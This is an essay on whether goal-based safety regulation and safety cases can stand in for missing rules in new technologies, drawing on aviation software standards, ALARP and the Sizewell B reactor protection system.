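# Whether goal-based safety arguments suit new technologies that lack established rules

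## Rules, goals and safety cases

Governments regulate the safety of aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and other hazardous products by setting requirements for developers and operators. Prescriptive regulation specifies the measures they must take, while goal-based regulation specifies the safety result they must achieve and lets them choose the means. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff. A prescriptive regulator orders the owner to install a rail one metre high at the edge. A goal-based regulator orders the owner to prevent people from falling off, which the owner may do by installing a rail, putting a fence well back from the edge, posting a warden or closing the path.

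An owner who has to install a rail knows when the job is done, and an inspector can check it with a tape measure, whereas an owner who has to prevent falls has more freedom but also more to prove, for instance that a warden is still there after dark. In *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a study for the British government, Decker (2018) traces this difference to when someone decides what the requirement means. The drafter of a 70 mph motorway limit decides in advance, and a camera can enforce it. If the duty is instead to drive no faster than is prudent, the driver decides on the road, and a police officer has to judge whether the driver got it right. Driving at 70 in thick fog, for example, would probably breach that duty even though it is within the limit.

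Few regimes are purely goal-based or purely rule-based. Regulators attach guidance to their goals and exceptions to their rules, so Decker prefers to call a regime more goal-like or more rule-like. People subject to a mixed regime can wrongly assume that a familiar numerical threshold defines their whole duty. WorkSafe New Zealand, in *Working at height in NZ*, warns that many people think a fall of less than three metres calls for no precautions, when the law there requires reasonably practicable steps against a fall from any height. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the country's health and safety law as primarily goal-setting.

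### The safety case

A regulator who sets a goal needs a way to tell whether a developer has met it. British high-hazard industries usually use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) take essentially this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* Operators of nuclear power stations and petrochemical plants have to submit a safety case to their regulator, and independent assessors typically examine and challenge it.

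A safety case consists of a claim the developer makes, evidence such as test results, records and analyses, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, holds that all safety certification rests on this structure, even if nobody writes the argument down, and gives the example of fire in an aircraft's cargo hold. The designers fit an automatic system to detect and suppress fires, then have to consider what could stop it from working and what new hazards it introduces.

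Suppose the claim is that a fire in the cargo hold will not destroy the aircraft. Under American and European guidance, a catastrophic failure condition like this should have a probability of about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight-hour. Rushby derives this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which adds up to about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then each of those 100 conditions can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour if none is to be expected in the life of the fleet.

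The argument might then go as follows, using invented figures. Fires start in holds once in 10⁷ flight-hours, and the suppression system fails to put out one fire in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, which meets the target. But the multiplication is valid only if the fire does not disable the system, which it can do by burning through the detector's wiring. So the argument needs a further claim, supported by its own evidence, that the wiring survives long enough for the system to discharge.

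Evidence can come from testing, experience in service and analysis, which here could mean test fires in a full-size mock-up, airline records of past hold fires, and a study of the wiring routes. Penny and colleagues also separate direct evidence, which bears on the claim itself, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence can be trusted. A film of the test fire going out is direct evidence, while proof that the mock-up had the same volume and airflow as the real hold is backing evidence. For software, Penny and colleagues say testing can convincingly demonstrate a mean time between failures of no more than about 100,000 hours. Where the consequences of failure are serious, they expect a second, independent argument.

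The suppression system also brings its own hazards. Extinguishing gas could leak into the cabin, a pressurised bottle could burst, or a false alarm could send the crew to an unsuitable runway in bad weather. The designers might deal with false alarms by fitting two detectors and discharging the gas only when both detect a fire, but this system will miss more real fires, so the one-in-100 figure no longer holds and they have to recalculate it. They therefore work on the argument and the design together, revising each as the other changes.

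Work on the safety case continues after the aircraft enters service. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by members of a British professional network for safety engineers, advises developers to state their assumptions and to revise the case whenever the design, use or available knowledge changes. If airlines start to carry large consignments of lithium batteries, which burn differently from suitcases, the old test fires no longer support the claim.

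### How safe is safe enough

"Acceptably safe" needs a threshold. British regulators use a test called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", whose wording goes back to the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The operator must weigh each risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may leave out a safety measure only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not.

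This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which supports a measure when its benefit exceeds its cost. Under ALARP, the operator may have to adopt a measure whose cost exceeds its benefit, so long as the excess is not gross, and the excess the operator must bear grows with the initial risk. The test does not require zero risk, and HSE tells its staff to expect some accidents even where an operator has done everything the law demands.

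Inspectors usually compare what the operator has done with good practice rather than calculating costs and benefits. Good practice means the controls that HSE has recognised, after discussion with employers, unions and others, as satisfying the law. HSE acknowledges that a new technology may have no relevant good practice. The operator should then follow existing practice where it applies, consider what more could be done, and assess each further measure from first principles, with a formal cost-benefit analysis if necessary.

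ALARP can also be the top-level goal outside coal mining. Penny and colleagues describe SW01, a set of goal-based requirements that the UK Civil Aviation Authority was drafting for air traffic software. Its prime objective is that the risks of deploying the software be tolerable and ALARP. The regulator's version also requires arguments and evidence to be available to demonstrate this, so a supplier does not pass if its software is safe but it cannot show that.

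Lawyers and ministers are now arguing over the word "grossly" in the UK's gross disproportion test. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, cites a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court that called the test an unjustified gloss on the statute. In November 2025 a government-appointed taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing it with a test of plain proportionality, a change Nail's law firm had lobbied for. The government responded in March 2026 by promising to define gross disproportion in legislation for nuclear employers, and aimed to finish by the end of the year. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported in September that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had seen significant progress and that some promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

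### Where established rules come from

Penny and colleagues call prescriptive regulations "a distillation of past experience", and much of that experience consists of accidents. In aviation, Rushby writes, investigators examine every accident and incident, and their findings inform later standards and certifications. Sometimes a single disaster changes the law. Sujan and colleagues trace legislation on major industrial accidents to the 1976 accident at a small chemical works in Seveso, Italy. They trace the duty of British offshore operators to write safety cases to the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The Piper Alpha case shows that accidents can lead to goal-based duties as well as detailed rules.

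A technology's operating experience is its record in service, including uneventful use as well as faults and accidents. Engineers learn from it which precautions matter and which are wasted effort.

Committees turn this material into standards. A standard is a published, agreed specification of how to build, test or document a class of systems. The US National Academies define a regulation as a binding command. A standard does not have that force by itself, but a regulator can accept it as a means of compliance, which is a way of showing that a requirement is met. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178B, a version of the standard for aircraft software, as one way to gain approval, but not the only one. DO-178B contains 66 objectives, all of which apply to the most critical software. Developers choose their own methods, which puts the standard some way towards the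 goal-based end of Decker's range.

Rushby suggests that a committee writing a standard is in effect building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. Members argue over what evidence to require and why, then publish the requirements without the reasons. This matters when a developer wants to use a different method and must show that it serves the same purpose. For example, one DO-178B objective requires a demanding form of test coverage. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but it also forces developers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no test can reach. A substitute could serve the first purpose but not the other two without anyone noticing.

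The process is slow. DO-178 appeared in 1982, DO-178A in 1985, DO-178B in 1992 and DO-178C in 2012. This has been tolerable for aircraft because generations of airliners are 10 or 20 years apart and closely resemble one another. Programming changes faster, and much of what DO-178C added was guidance on software methods developed since DO-178B. Documents that support a goal-based regime also need revision. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation spent eight weeks in the summer of 2026 consulting on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, with a final text due in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

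### Kinds of novelty

Here, a "novel" technology is one with too little operating experience or agreed practice to support detailed rules. The term covers several quite different situations.

The least novel case is a new design of a known machine, such as the next airliner from an established manufacturer. Engineers know most of the hazards, and most of the existing rules still apply, so the developer mainly has to argue that the differences are safe.

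When a new technology takes over an existing job, the goal is familiar but the mechanism is new. A computer may replace the electrical relays that shut down a reactor, or software may replace a human driver. The old method provides a benchmark, such as how often human drivers crash. It is much less useful for predicting how the replacement will fail, because a tired driver and a faulty image-recognition program go wrong in different circumstances.

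In the third situation, a new technology's uses are not settled. People use a general-purpose AI model to write software, answer medical questions and do things its developer never listed. A safety case covers a specific use in a specific setting, so somebody has to choose both before anyone can write the top-level claim.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. A reactor with an unfamiliar coolant is nominally a new design of a known machine, yet much of the operating record of water-cooled plants does not apply to it. Regulators have also found it hard to say how much extra assurance a developer should provide for a novel system. SW01's drafters graded the rigour of evidence on a five-level scale and thought a novel solution should raise a system's level, but they could not find an acceptable procedure for setting the level and left it out of the published draft.

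Defenders of goal-based regulation call it the only workable approach for a technology too new to have detailed rules. Critics reply that such a field also lacks the evidence and expertise needed for a sound argument. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, treated the preference for goals or rules as a matter of rival worldviews and reached no definitive conclusion on whether evidence could decide between them. The question is whether a developer's argument can replace rules that nobody can yet write, and for which kinds of novelty.

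## The argument for goal-based regulation in new fields, and the objections

The British defence of goal-based regulation draws on two official reports. A committee under Lord Robens reported on safety and health at work in 1972, and Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster reported in 1990. Penny and colleagues credit the two reports with turning British regulators towards goals, and take from them several complaints about detailed rules. Applied to a new technology, the argument has five steps:

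1. Detailed safety rules record what people learned from earlier systems.
2. A new technology has few earlier systems to learn from.
3. Rules borrowed from older technologies may therefore be useless for it, or may even create dangers.
4. The innovator knows the design better than the regulator does, and so is best placed to make it safe.
5. The regulator should therefore set a goal and require the innovator to argue, with evidence, that the design meets it.

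Penny and colleagues add two complaints that apply to older technologies as well. Rules record the best practice at the time they were written, and can prevent firms from adopting better methods. Rules also blur responsibility, because a firm that has taken every listed measure has done its legal duty. If an accident still happens, people blame the rules and the regulator who set them.

### How strong the steps are

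The claims about experience are hard to dispute. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) thinks that rules drawn from past accidents work well for building codes but do not anticipate new kinds of failure. He thinks these failures matter more as systems become more complex and less like their predecessors.

Old rules can also do harm. Suppose a rule requires water sprinklers in every workshop. Sprinklers protect a carpentry shop, but they make a fire worse in a workshop that handles sodium, which reacts violently with water. Most old rules don't cause this problem. The sodium workshop still needs exits, alarms and ventilation, so a regulator has to review the old rules one by one before discarding any.

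The claim about the innovator is weaker. Designers know how a system should work, but many hazards come from circumstances they did not consider. In 2011, Rushby distinguished between correct software, which does what its written requirements specify, and perfect software, which never causes a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software therefore needs the right requirements as well. A program that manages an aircraft's fuel is correct if it pumps fuel between the tanks exactly as specified. To be perfect, it must also keep the aircraft balanced, avoid overloading the structure and keep the engines supplied, even if the specification left one of these out.

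According to Rushby, most software errors come from mistaken requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading, as its designers had specified. People outside the design team sometimes know more about such hazards than the designers do. Pilots know how a confusing alarm affects a crew, and regulators have seen accidents involving many manufacturers' products.

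The earlier steps also don't fully support the conclusion. Even if the borrowed rules are useless, a safety argument is a good substitute only if the innovator can get evidence before the technology is used and someone else can judge it. If either condition fails, the regulator has other choices, such as refusing approval or allowing limited use until there is more experience.

### Whether there is evidence to argue from

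A new field has few rules because it has few records of accidents, trials or service to learn from, and a developer would cite those same records as evidence. The developer of a new kind of aircraft fire suppression system, for example, has no airline records of how often it fails.

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, an MIT working paper, argued that it is difficult to provide evidence that anything is safe. Wilkinson, in a review that reuses Leveson's title, replied that prescriptive rules have exactly the same problem. A rule implies that following it will ensure safety, and that claim also needs evidence. Wilkinson regulated North Sea oil for HSE in the 1990s and worked on the safety case regime there, so the reply partly defends Wilkinson's own work.

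The evidence behind a standard can be thin even in a mature field such as aircraft software. DO-178B sets 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 65 for software at the next level down, whose failure could severely reduce safety margins but not destroy the aircraft. Yet the guidance allows these less severe failures a hundred times as often, at about one in 10⁷ flight-hours. Rushby calls the relationship between the objectives and the failure rates a conundrum and says it has had very little attention.

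One explanation, which Rushby traces to Littlewood and other researchers, starts from the chance that the software is perfect. Consider a system that acts only when something calls on it, like a fire suppressor. Perfect software never fails, so:

chance of failure on a call = chance that the software is imperfect × chance that imperfect software fails on a call

Suppose engineers estimate a one in 1,000 chance that their software is imperfect, and tests indicate that even imperfect software would fail no more than once in 1,000 calls. Multiplying these figures gives one failure in a million calls. To support that number by testing alone, the engineers would need several million calls without a failure.

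The figure for imperfection is a judgement about how the developer wrote the software, and an established industry can check it against the record of similar programs. In 2011, Rushby pointed out that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. A new industry has no such record, so it has to rely mainly on the tests, which support a much weaker claim.

Wilkinson's reply therefore answers anyone who thinks a committee could write good rules instead, because its members would be guessing too. A safety case has an advantage here, since missing evidence leaves a visible gap under a particular claim. Rushby warns that a standard published without its reasons can leave some part of an unusual system with too little scrutiny, without anyone noticing. But the system should not be approved just because a committee would know as little as the developer. If the developer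 cannot fill the gap, the regulator can see what nobody knows yet and may reasonably decide to wait.

### Judging a one-off argument

Even when the developer has evidence, the regulator still has to decide whether it is enough, and in a new field there may be nothing to compare it with. Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada explain this objection in a talk, *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), by distinguishing normal from radical design. (An assurance case is a safety case widened to cover other properties, such as security.) In normal design, engineers follow established methods, which come with standard analyses and measurements. In radical design, some of these are missing, for instance because the technology is untried.

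When every developer submits a different safety argument, a regulator has no common measure to check them against. Maibaum and colleagues argue that certifiers then have little chance to build up expertise, because the kind of evidence changes from one application to the next, and that they could not cope with hundreds of one-off cases. Civil engineering, by contrast, is mostly normal design, and its standards can include specific measures. One clause of Canada's standard for concrete buildings sets a minimum strength of 20 megapascals at 28 days, which an inspector can check by crushing a sample.

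There is also no accepted test of a good safety argument. In mathematics, anyone who accepts the premises and the rules of logic has to accept the conclusion, but the steps of a safety case only make their conclusions likely. Rushby wrote in 2015 that there was no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess such reasoning.

Specialists disagree about whether safety cases should draw on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who published a general scheme for arguments in the 1950s. Rushby thinks it unfortunate that some pioneers of safety cases did so, because Toulmin wrote about fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises, and gave up the principle that one can check the reasoning separately from its subject matter. Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues, in *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, view the scheme more favourably because it allows for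 doubt about the premises, the inference and the conclusion.

Doubts also combine in ways that are hard to calculate. Suppose a claim depends on five sub-claims, all of which must hold, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. The chance that all five hold is about 77% (0.95⁵) if they are independent, 95% if they would all fail together, and 75% if no two would ever fail together. A real safety case may have hundreds of sub-claims, and the assessor rarely knows how they are related. Wassyng and colleagues say there is no accepted theory for calculating confidence in the whole from confidence in the parts.

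Penny and colleagues propose that the regulator narrow the range of arguments in advance by defining what counts as an acceptable argument and supporting evidence for each goal. The developer may then use any standard, but has to show that the resulting evidence stays within those bounds. Assessors can also ask direct questions about results, such as how the developer knows that a display updates within a given number of seconds. This approach works when the regulator already understands the job, as the Civil Aviation Authority understood air traffic control, but it helps less when the regulator does not yet know which questions to ask.

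The Canadian objection is strongest in a field that is no longer new. Maibaum and colleagues complain that software engineers have avoided developing a body of normal design, and that safety cases encourage them to continue. No form of regulation has a normal method for evaluating the first machine of its kind, but by the tenth, regulators should be comparing machines on the same basis, which they cannot do if each developer is still inventing a different argument.

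### Authors who look for support

The people who write a safety case usually want it approved. Leveson warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion one already holds and ignore evidence against it. Engineers who have to show that a suppression system puts out fires may test it on the fires they expect it to put out. If their task were to make the system fail, they might test it with a burning battery, a blocked nozzle or a badly sealed door.

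*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) replies that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. This is sensible advice, but people writing safety cases may be unable to follow it fully. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

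Wilkinson accepts the danger and relies on the regulator to deal with it. The British and Australian offshore regimes strongly emphasize rigorous challenge by the regulator, whose staff Wilkinson believes have had higher status and pay than their American counterparts. Wilkinson also says that Leveson's paper gives too little attention to the regulator's role.

An outside challenger can correct for the author's bias even if the challenger is biased too, but has to know enough to find the flaw. North Sea inspectors dealt with an industry that had been drilling for decades. In a new field, most people with the necessary knowledge may work for the developers, so Wilkinson's remedy of outside challenge is weakest where regulators have the least experience.

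Leveson also complained that engineers who write the safety case after finishing the design can only justify what they have already built. In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins rejected the premise that safety cases only appear at the end of development, though they took the risk of confirmation bias seriously.

Good practice is to start a safety case early, but many are started late. Wassyng and colleagues report that the industrial cases they have seen were clearly written late, and that manufacturers regarded them as a necessary evil for convincing a certifier. The top-level claim of one early submission amounted to saying that the company had followed an accepted process. Most of these documents are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how typical they are.

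### What a committee adds

Having a committee write a standard offers some protection against one author's blind spots. Rushby suggested in 2011 that the social process behind a standard, and the skills and institutions that grow up around it, may provide stronger support than a "solitary safety case". Rushby reported particular concern about cases with novel elements, citing the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case an independent review found worthless after a crash in 2006.

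DO-178B had several kinds of support. Manufacturers, regulators and other interested parties wrote it together, in meetings legally required to be open to the public. Few companies build aircraft systems, and most have long experience. Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, which makes it less likely that two companies will each leave a problem to the other. The US Federal Aviation Administration also authorises engineers inside the companies to oversee compliance and review the software at several stages of its development. The companies pay these engineers, which looks like a conflict of interest, but the engineers can know their systems better than an outside reviewer would.

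Very little of this exists at the start of a new field. A committee of rival firms would probably still catch some errors that one firm's staff had missed, but it would have little experience to put into a standard. Developers who write safety cases could get similar scrutiny by showing them to one another. Penny and colleagues recommended industry safety clubs for this purpose in 2001, but conceded that it might be hard to find cases that were not commercially confidential. Twenty years later, Habli and colleagues found very little reported reuse of argument patterns, which are argument structures that engineers can adapt to other systems. They blamed this mainly on how few people publish their experiences.

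The variety of designs in a field matters as well as its age. Leveson discussed American nuclear submarines, which Wilkinson thought a poor comparison for offshore oil. A single navy runs a small number of submarine classes, whereas offshore installations belong to many companies and range from drilling rigs to floating production vessels. The submarines are alike enough for detailed rules to be possible. Rushby contrasts airliners with medical devices in the same way. A new field can therefore have useful common rules earlier if its designs soon converge than if each developer builds something different.

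### Templates agreed in advance

Maibaum and colleagues were unconvinced by the case against rules. They said civil engineers update their codes frequently and in an orderly way, so rules need not be static. They saw some merit in the argument about responsibility, but thought the same problem existed in all engineering and had caused no real trouble. They also found it strange that advocates of safety cases favour creativity and progress over safety.

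Wassyng and colleagues like safety cases as a way to organise an argument but dislike the freedom to invent a new kind each time. In 2010 they thought that templates might help certifiers, though probably not enough. Templates became their main proposal in the later *New Standards* chapter. They argue there that most software standards specify a process, which makes a good product more likely but doesn't guarantee that any particular product is good. These standards mostly lack a list of the evidence that a developer must produce and criteria for accepting it.

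They explain their alternative with two related products, an insulin pump and a painkiller pump. Engineers write a full assurance case for each, mark the differences, and combine the two cases into a template that keeps the shared claims and marks the other branches as optional or as alternatives. At the bottom of each branch, the template describes the evidence a developer must supply and the criteria it must meet. For a test report, the criteria might cover how much of the program the tests exercised and how many failures remained at installation.

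A developer receives the template before starting work and can design the product with this evidence in mind. If some of the evidence can't be obtained, the developer may offer a substitute but must record the change and explain why the substitute supports the same claim.

Agreed templates would address several of the objections. Certifiers would see the same structure each time, developers could not adjust the criteria after seeing their results, and a whole community would have examined the argument. But a new technology has no template at first. The pump example needs two products of the same type, and Wassyng and colleagues expect template writers to draw on knowledge practitioners have built up over many years. Templates could shorten the wait between the first few products and the first standard, but the first developer would still have to work without a template.

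### SW01 and the problem of novelty

The drafters of SW01, the British requirements for air traffic software, tried to limit the range of acceptable arguments without prescribing how developers should write their programs. They divided the regulator's overall goal into four objectives, and a provider had to support each with arguments and evidence:

- Configuration consistency: all the evidence comes from a known version of the software with known settings, since a test of last year's version may be irrelevant to this year's.
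- Requirements validity: the safety requirements correctly state what is necessary and sufficient for safety.
- Requirements satisfaction: the software meets those requirements.
- Requirements traceability: engineers can follow each safety requirement through the design into the finished program, and nothing else in the program undermines safety. A function that prints traffic statistics has no safety role, for example, but it could still slow down a radar display.

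For a new technology, requirements validity is likely to be the hardest of these to show. A team can test whether a display updates within two seconds, but that test cannot establish whether two seconds is fast enough or whether the team has overlooked another requirement. Some hazards appear only during development, for instance when a team chooses an operating system, so SW01 expected the provider to analyse every design decision for hazards and to add a safety requirement wherever the software had to guard against one.

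Each claim needed direct and backing evidence, and at the higher levels of rigour it also needed a second, independent argument, partly because testing can prove only so much. Penny and colleagues add that the deeper an argument is, the more likely its writers are to miss something.

SW01 was still a draft when Penny and colleagues described it, so their findings about contractors come from other goal-based standards, including parts of the Ministry of Defence's 00-55 and 00-56. Although these standards had been in use for several years, some contractors still struggled to form a reasonable argument or provide convincing evidence. They were used to documenting their effort, but now had to show how the product behaved.

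Safety specialists were scarce, and outside specialists might not know the industry or how the contractor had built the product. Companies often expected them to justify a finished design. Some evidence was also missing. A contractor might have bought a component with no record of its reliability, or logged its faults but not its hours of operation, which made it impossible to calculate a failure rate.

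Penny and colleagues thought training, worked examples and better tools could overcome these difficulties, but full adoption might take several years. Their contractors belonged to an established defence industry with an experienced customer, so a start-up in a new field is likely to find the task harder.

The drafters tried to adjust the required evidence for novelty, and they could easily name the relevant factors. A complex requirement, an unfamiliar solution or a long chain of inexperienced contractors should attract more attention than a near copy of an earlier system by one experienced firm. But none of the scoring methods and decision graphs they tried was suitable for a regulation. Too much rigour makes a project slower and more expensive, while too little may put people at risk. The draft left the service provider to set the level of rigour and the regulator to accept it, so any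 allowance for novelty depended on what the two could agree.

In 2007 the Ministry of Defence published a partial answer, the McDermid Square, in a later version of 00-56. One side of the square represents the novelty of the problem and the other the novelty of the solution. As either increases, the developer has to provide a more extensive argument, more evidence and more independence. The square doesn't specify how much more. It also requires the most evidence when both the problem and the solution are highly novel, which is when a developer is likely to have the least.

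### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Habli and colleagues use the McDermid Square to sketch an experiment. They imagine two pieces of aircraft software, one that controls the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner and one that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. Engineers would use a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards or the documents that DO-178C calls for. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well the engineers understood the ways software could contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

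One plausible result of the study is that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference to the brakes but would reduce the number of events in the taxiing system. That would be strong evidence for using safety cases with new technologies. Habli and colleagues say the study would be expensive, and they do not know whether industry would pay for it.

The existing evidence is much weaker. Habli and colleagues found little serious research into whether money spent on safety cases would do more good if spent on other safety work. The main study, published by NASA, relied on earlier literature and interviews about people's own experience. Accounts of successful large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli and colleagues stress that most other safety methods have the same problem. Companies will not build a complex system twice for an experiment, and major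 accidents are too rare to provide much data. Rae and McDermid left the choice between goals and rules open in 2012, and the 2021 review does not settle it.

The dispute over offshore oil shows how hard it is to judge safety cases by accident records. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that the paper gives no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. But by Wilkinson's account those data begin in the late 1990s, and the safety case regime began early in that decade, so they cannot show what changed when the regime started. Records of minor injuries are no substitute, because they do not correlate with the risk of a major explosion.

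Wilkinson puts more weight on a 2003 review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for HSE. It found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Because the review covered perceived benefits, it gives a plausible account of how safety cases help but does not show that they reduced accidents.

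The evidence for prescriptive rules in software is little better. Maibaum and colleagues, who favour such rules, concede that most software standards are based on anecdote and that well-founded experiments are rare. They admire civil engineering codes because engineers have confirmed the underlying theories by measurement, but a new field has not yet had time to do this.

### Four questions for a new technology

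With so little general evidence, the histories of particular technologies are the best guide to whether an argument can stand in for missing rules. Four questions bring out the points in dispute:

1. What rules already existed? The defence of goal-based regulation assumes that old rules fit badly, but a technology that takes over an existing job may inherit many that still make sense.
2. What evidence could the developer get before the technology went into use? Tests and analysis may be enough for a modest claim and far too little for a strong one.
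3. Who could judge the evidence, apart from the people who produced it? Independent reviewers need the time and authority to challenge the developer as well as the technical knowledge.
4. What later became a rule? If regulators turned the early arguments into standards or templates, those arguments helped to create the experience that the field lacked. If developers were still inventing new kinds of argument years later, the Canadian critics had good reason to worry.

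## Computer-based reactor protection at Sizewell B

Sizewell B is a nuclear power station on England's Suffolk coast that began supplying electricity in 1995. The American company Westinghouse designed its pressurised water reactor and supplied the primary protection system, a set of computers that shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. British regulators had to decide whether to accept this system when there were few standards for safety software and an important one was still in draft.

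The system compares plant measurements, such as temperatures and pressures, with fixed limits. If a measurement goes outside its limits, the system stops the nuclear reaction and starts emergency equipment such as cooling pumps. Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, describe four parallel channels. The system takes an action only when at least two of them call for it, so a single faulty sensor can't shut down the reactor or block a shutdown that the other channels call for. This protects well against worn-out parts but gives little protection against programming errors, because all four channels run identical copies of the software.

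The reactor protection program had 100,000 lines of code and about the same amount of configuration data, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group that Littlewood chaired. A modern novel, by the report's estimate, has about 10,000 lines. Some of the program's complexity came from a decision to make the design adaptable to future power stations, which made the code harder to understand and analyse.

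The plant also relies heavily on the computers. For 30 minutes after the computers detect a dangerous condition, operators cannot override the shutdown, although they can take helpful steps such as switching in extra cooling. The delay gives them time to work out what is happening.

### The rules that already existed

Reactor protection was well established, and its rules still made sense for a computer-based system. Designers had to duplicate equipment, keep the copies apart, make failures lead to a safe state and add a different kind of backup for important functions. The owner also had to meet the ALARP test. But these rules did not cover how to write or judge software.

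The main standard for software in nuclear safety systems was IEC 880, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 1986. Littlewood and colleagues thought its value was limited in Britain because it did not reflect ALARP or the use of safety cases. In June 1989 a minister told Parliament that the Ministry of Defence's standard for critical military software, 00-55, was still in development (Hansard, 1989). The Central Electricity Generating Board, which was building the station, could decide whether to use 00-55, and the regulator would consider that decision as part of the safety case.

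Canadian reactors had used computers to decide when to shut down since the early 1980s, and had accumulated 288 computer-years of operation by 1991. Every computer failure had been safe, meaning that it made an unnecessary shutdown more likely rather than a necessary one less likely. About one in four failures of the conventional equipment was potentially unsafe. Hansard (1992) records that the British regulator met its American, Canadian and French counterparts over several years. Experience in those countries was encouraging but only weak evidence about Sizewell B, which had a different program.

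### What the regulator asked for

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then part of HSE, normally expected a numerical estimate of how often a safety system would fail. Engineers can calculate this for a relay from the failure records of similar relays, but no comparable method existed for a large program. The Inspectorate therefore used what it called a special case procedure, in which the owner has to build a case from several kinds of evidence when the usual proof of reliability isn't available. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes the procedure from the regulator's side.

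The Inspectorate had strong powers to insist on this. According to Hansard (1990), it would not allow fuel loading, which the owner had planned for December 1993, until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system. The Inspectorate also published its demands in advance, which a minister summarised in Hansard as excellence of production, independent design assessment, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards.

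Excellence of production required the supplier to use good methods at every stage and keep records that others could check. Westinghouse's engineers set out the requirements in structured English documents, with logic diagrams to remove ambiguity. They wrote most of the program in the language PL/M-86, under coding rules that banned practices known to cause errors.

The independent assessment was unusually large. Nuclear Electric, the company that took over the station from the Generating Board, put about as much effort into evaluating the software as Westinghouse had put into developing it. In the defence industry, by comparison, independent assessment might cost a few per cent of the development budget. Nuclear Electric's assessors also used different techniques from the supplier's, so they produced new evidence as well as checking the supplier's.

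One of these techniques was static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. The assessors used a tool called MALPAS to analyse the code mathematically. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, calls the work "retrospective" because the analysts started from a program that others had already written. Such a program is harder to analyse than one designed for static analysis. Static analysis can expose an error that appears only at one exact combination of sensor readings, which a tester might never try. Tools like MALPAS were much weaker at finding timing errors, such as two computers exchanging data in the wrong order.

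Dynamic testing, in which engineers run the program, can catch some of those errors. A prototype was already being tested in 1990, though none of its hardware went into the reactor. In later tests, a simulator fed the system the signals it would receive during a plant fault, and testers checked how the system responded. Each test averaged about five minutes.

### How much testing can prove

Testers cannot try every possible input. Littlewood and colleagues imagine a program that reads 50 sensors, each with 100 possible values. It has 100⁵⁰ possible inputs, and testing one each second would take about 10⁹² years. Engineers also cannot safely assume that similar inputs give similar results. A bridge that survives a load of 10 tonnes will usually survive five, but a program can work at one temperature reading and fail at the next.

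A sample of tests can still support a statistical claim. Suppose the system fails on a proportion *p* of demands, a demand being an occasion when the reactor needs it to act. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, the engineers need enough tests that a system as bad as *p* would pass them all with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

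(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 99% confidence and five minutes a test, the formula gives these figures for a single test rig running day and night:

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 460,000 | over 4 years |

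"99% confidence" here means that a system with a failure probability of one in 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of passing all 4,600 tests. Showing that the probability is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, so testing soon becomes impractical for much stronger claims.

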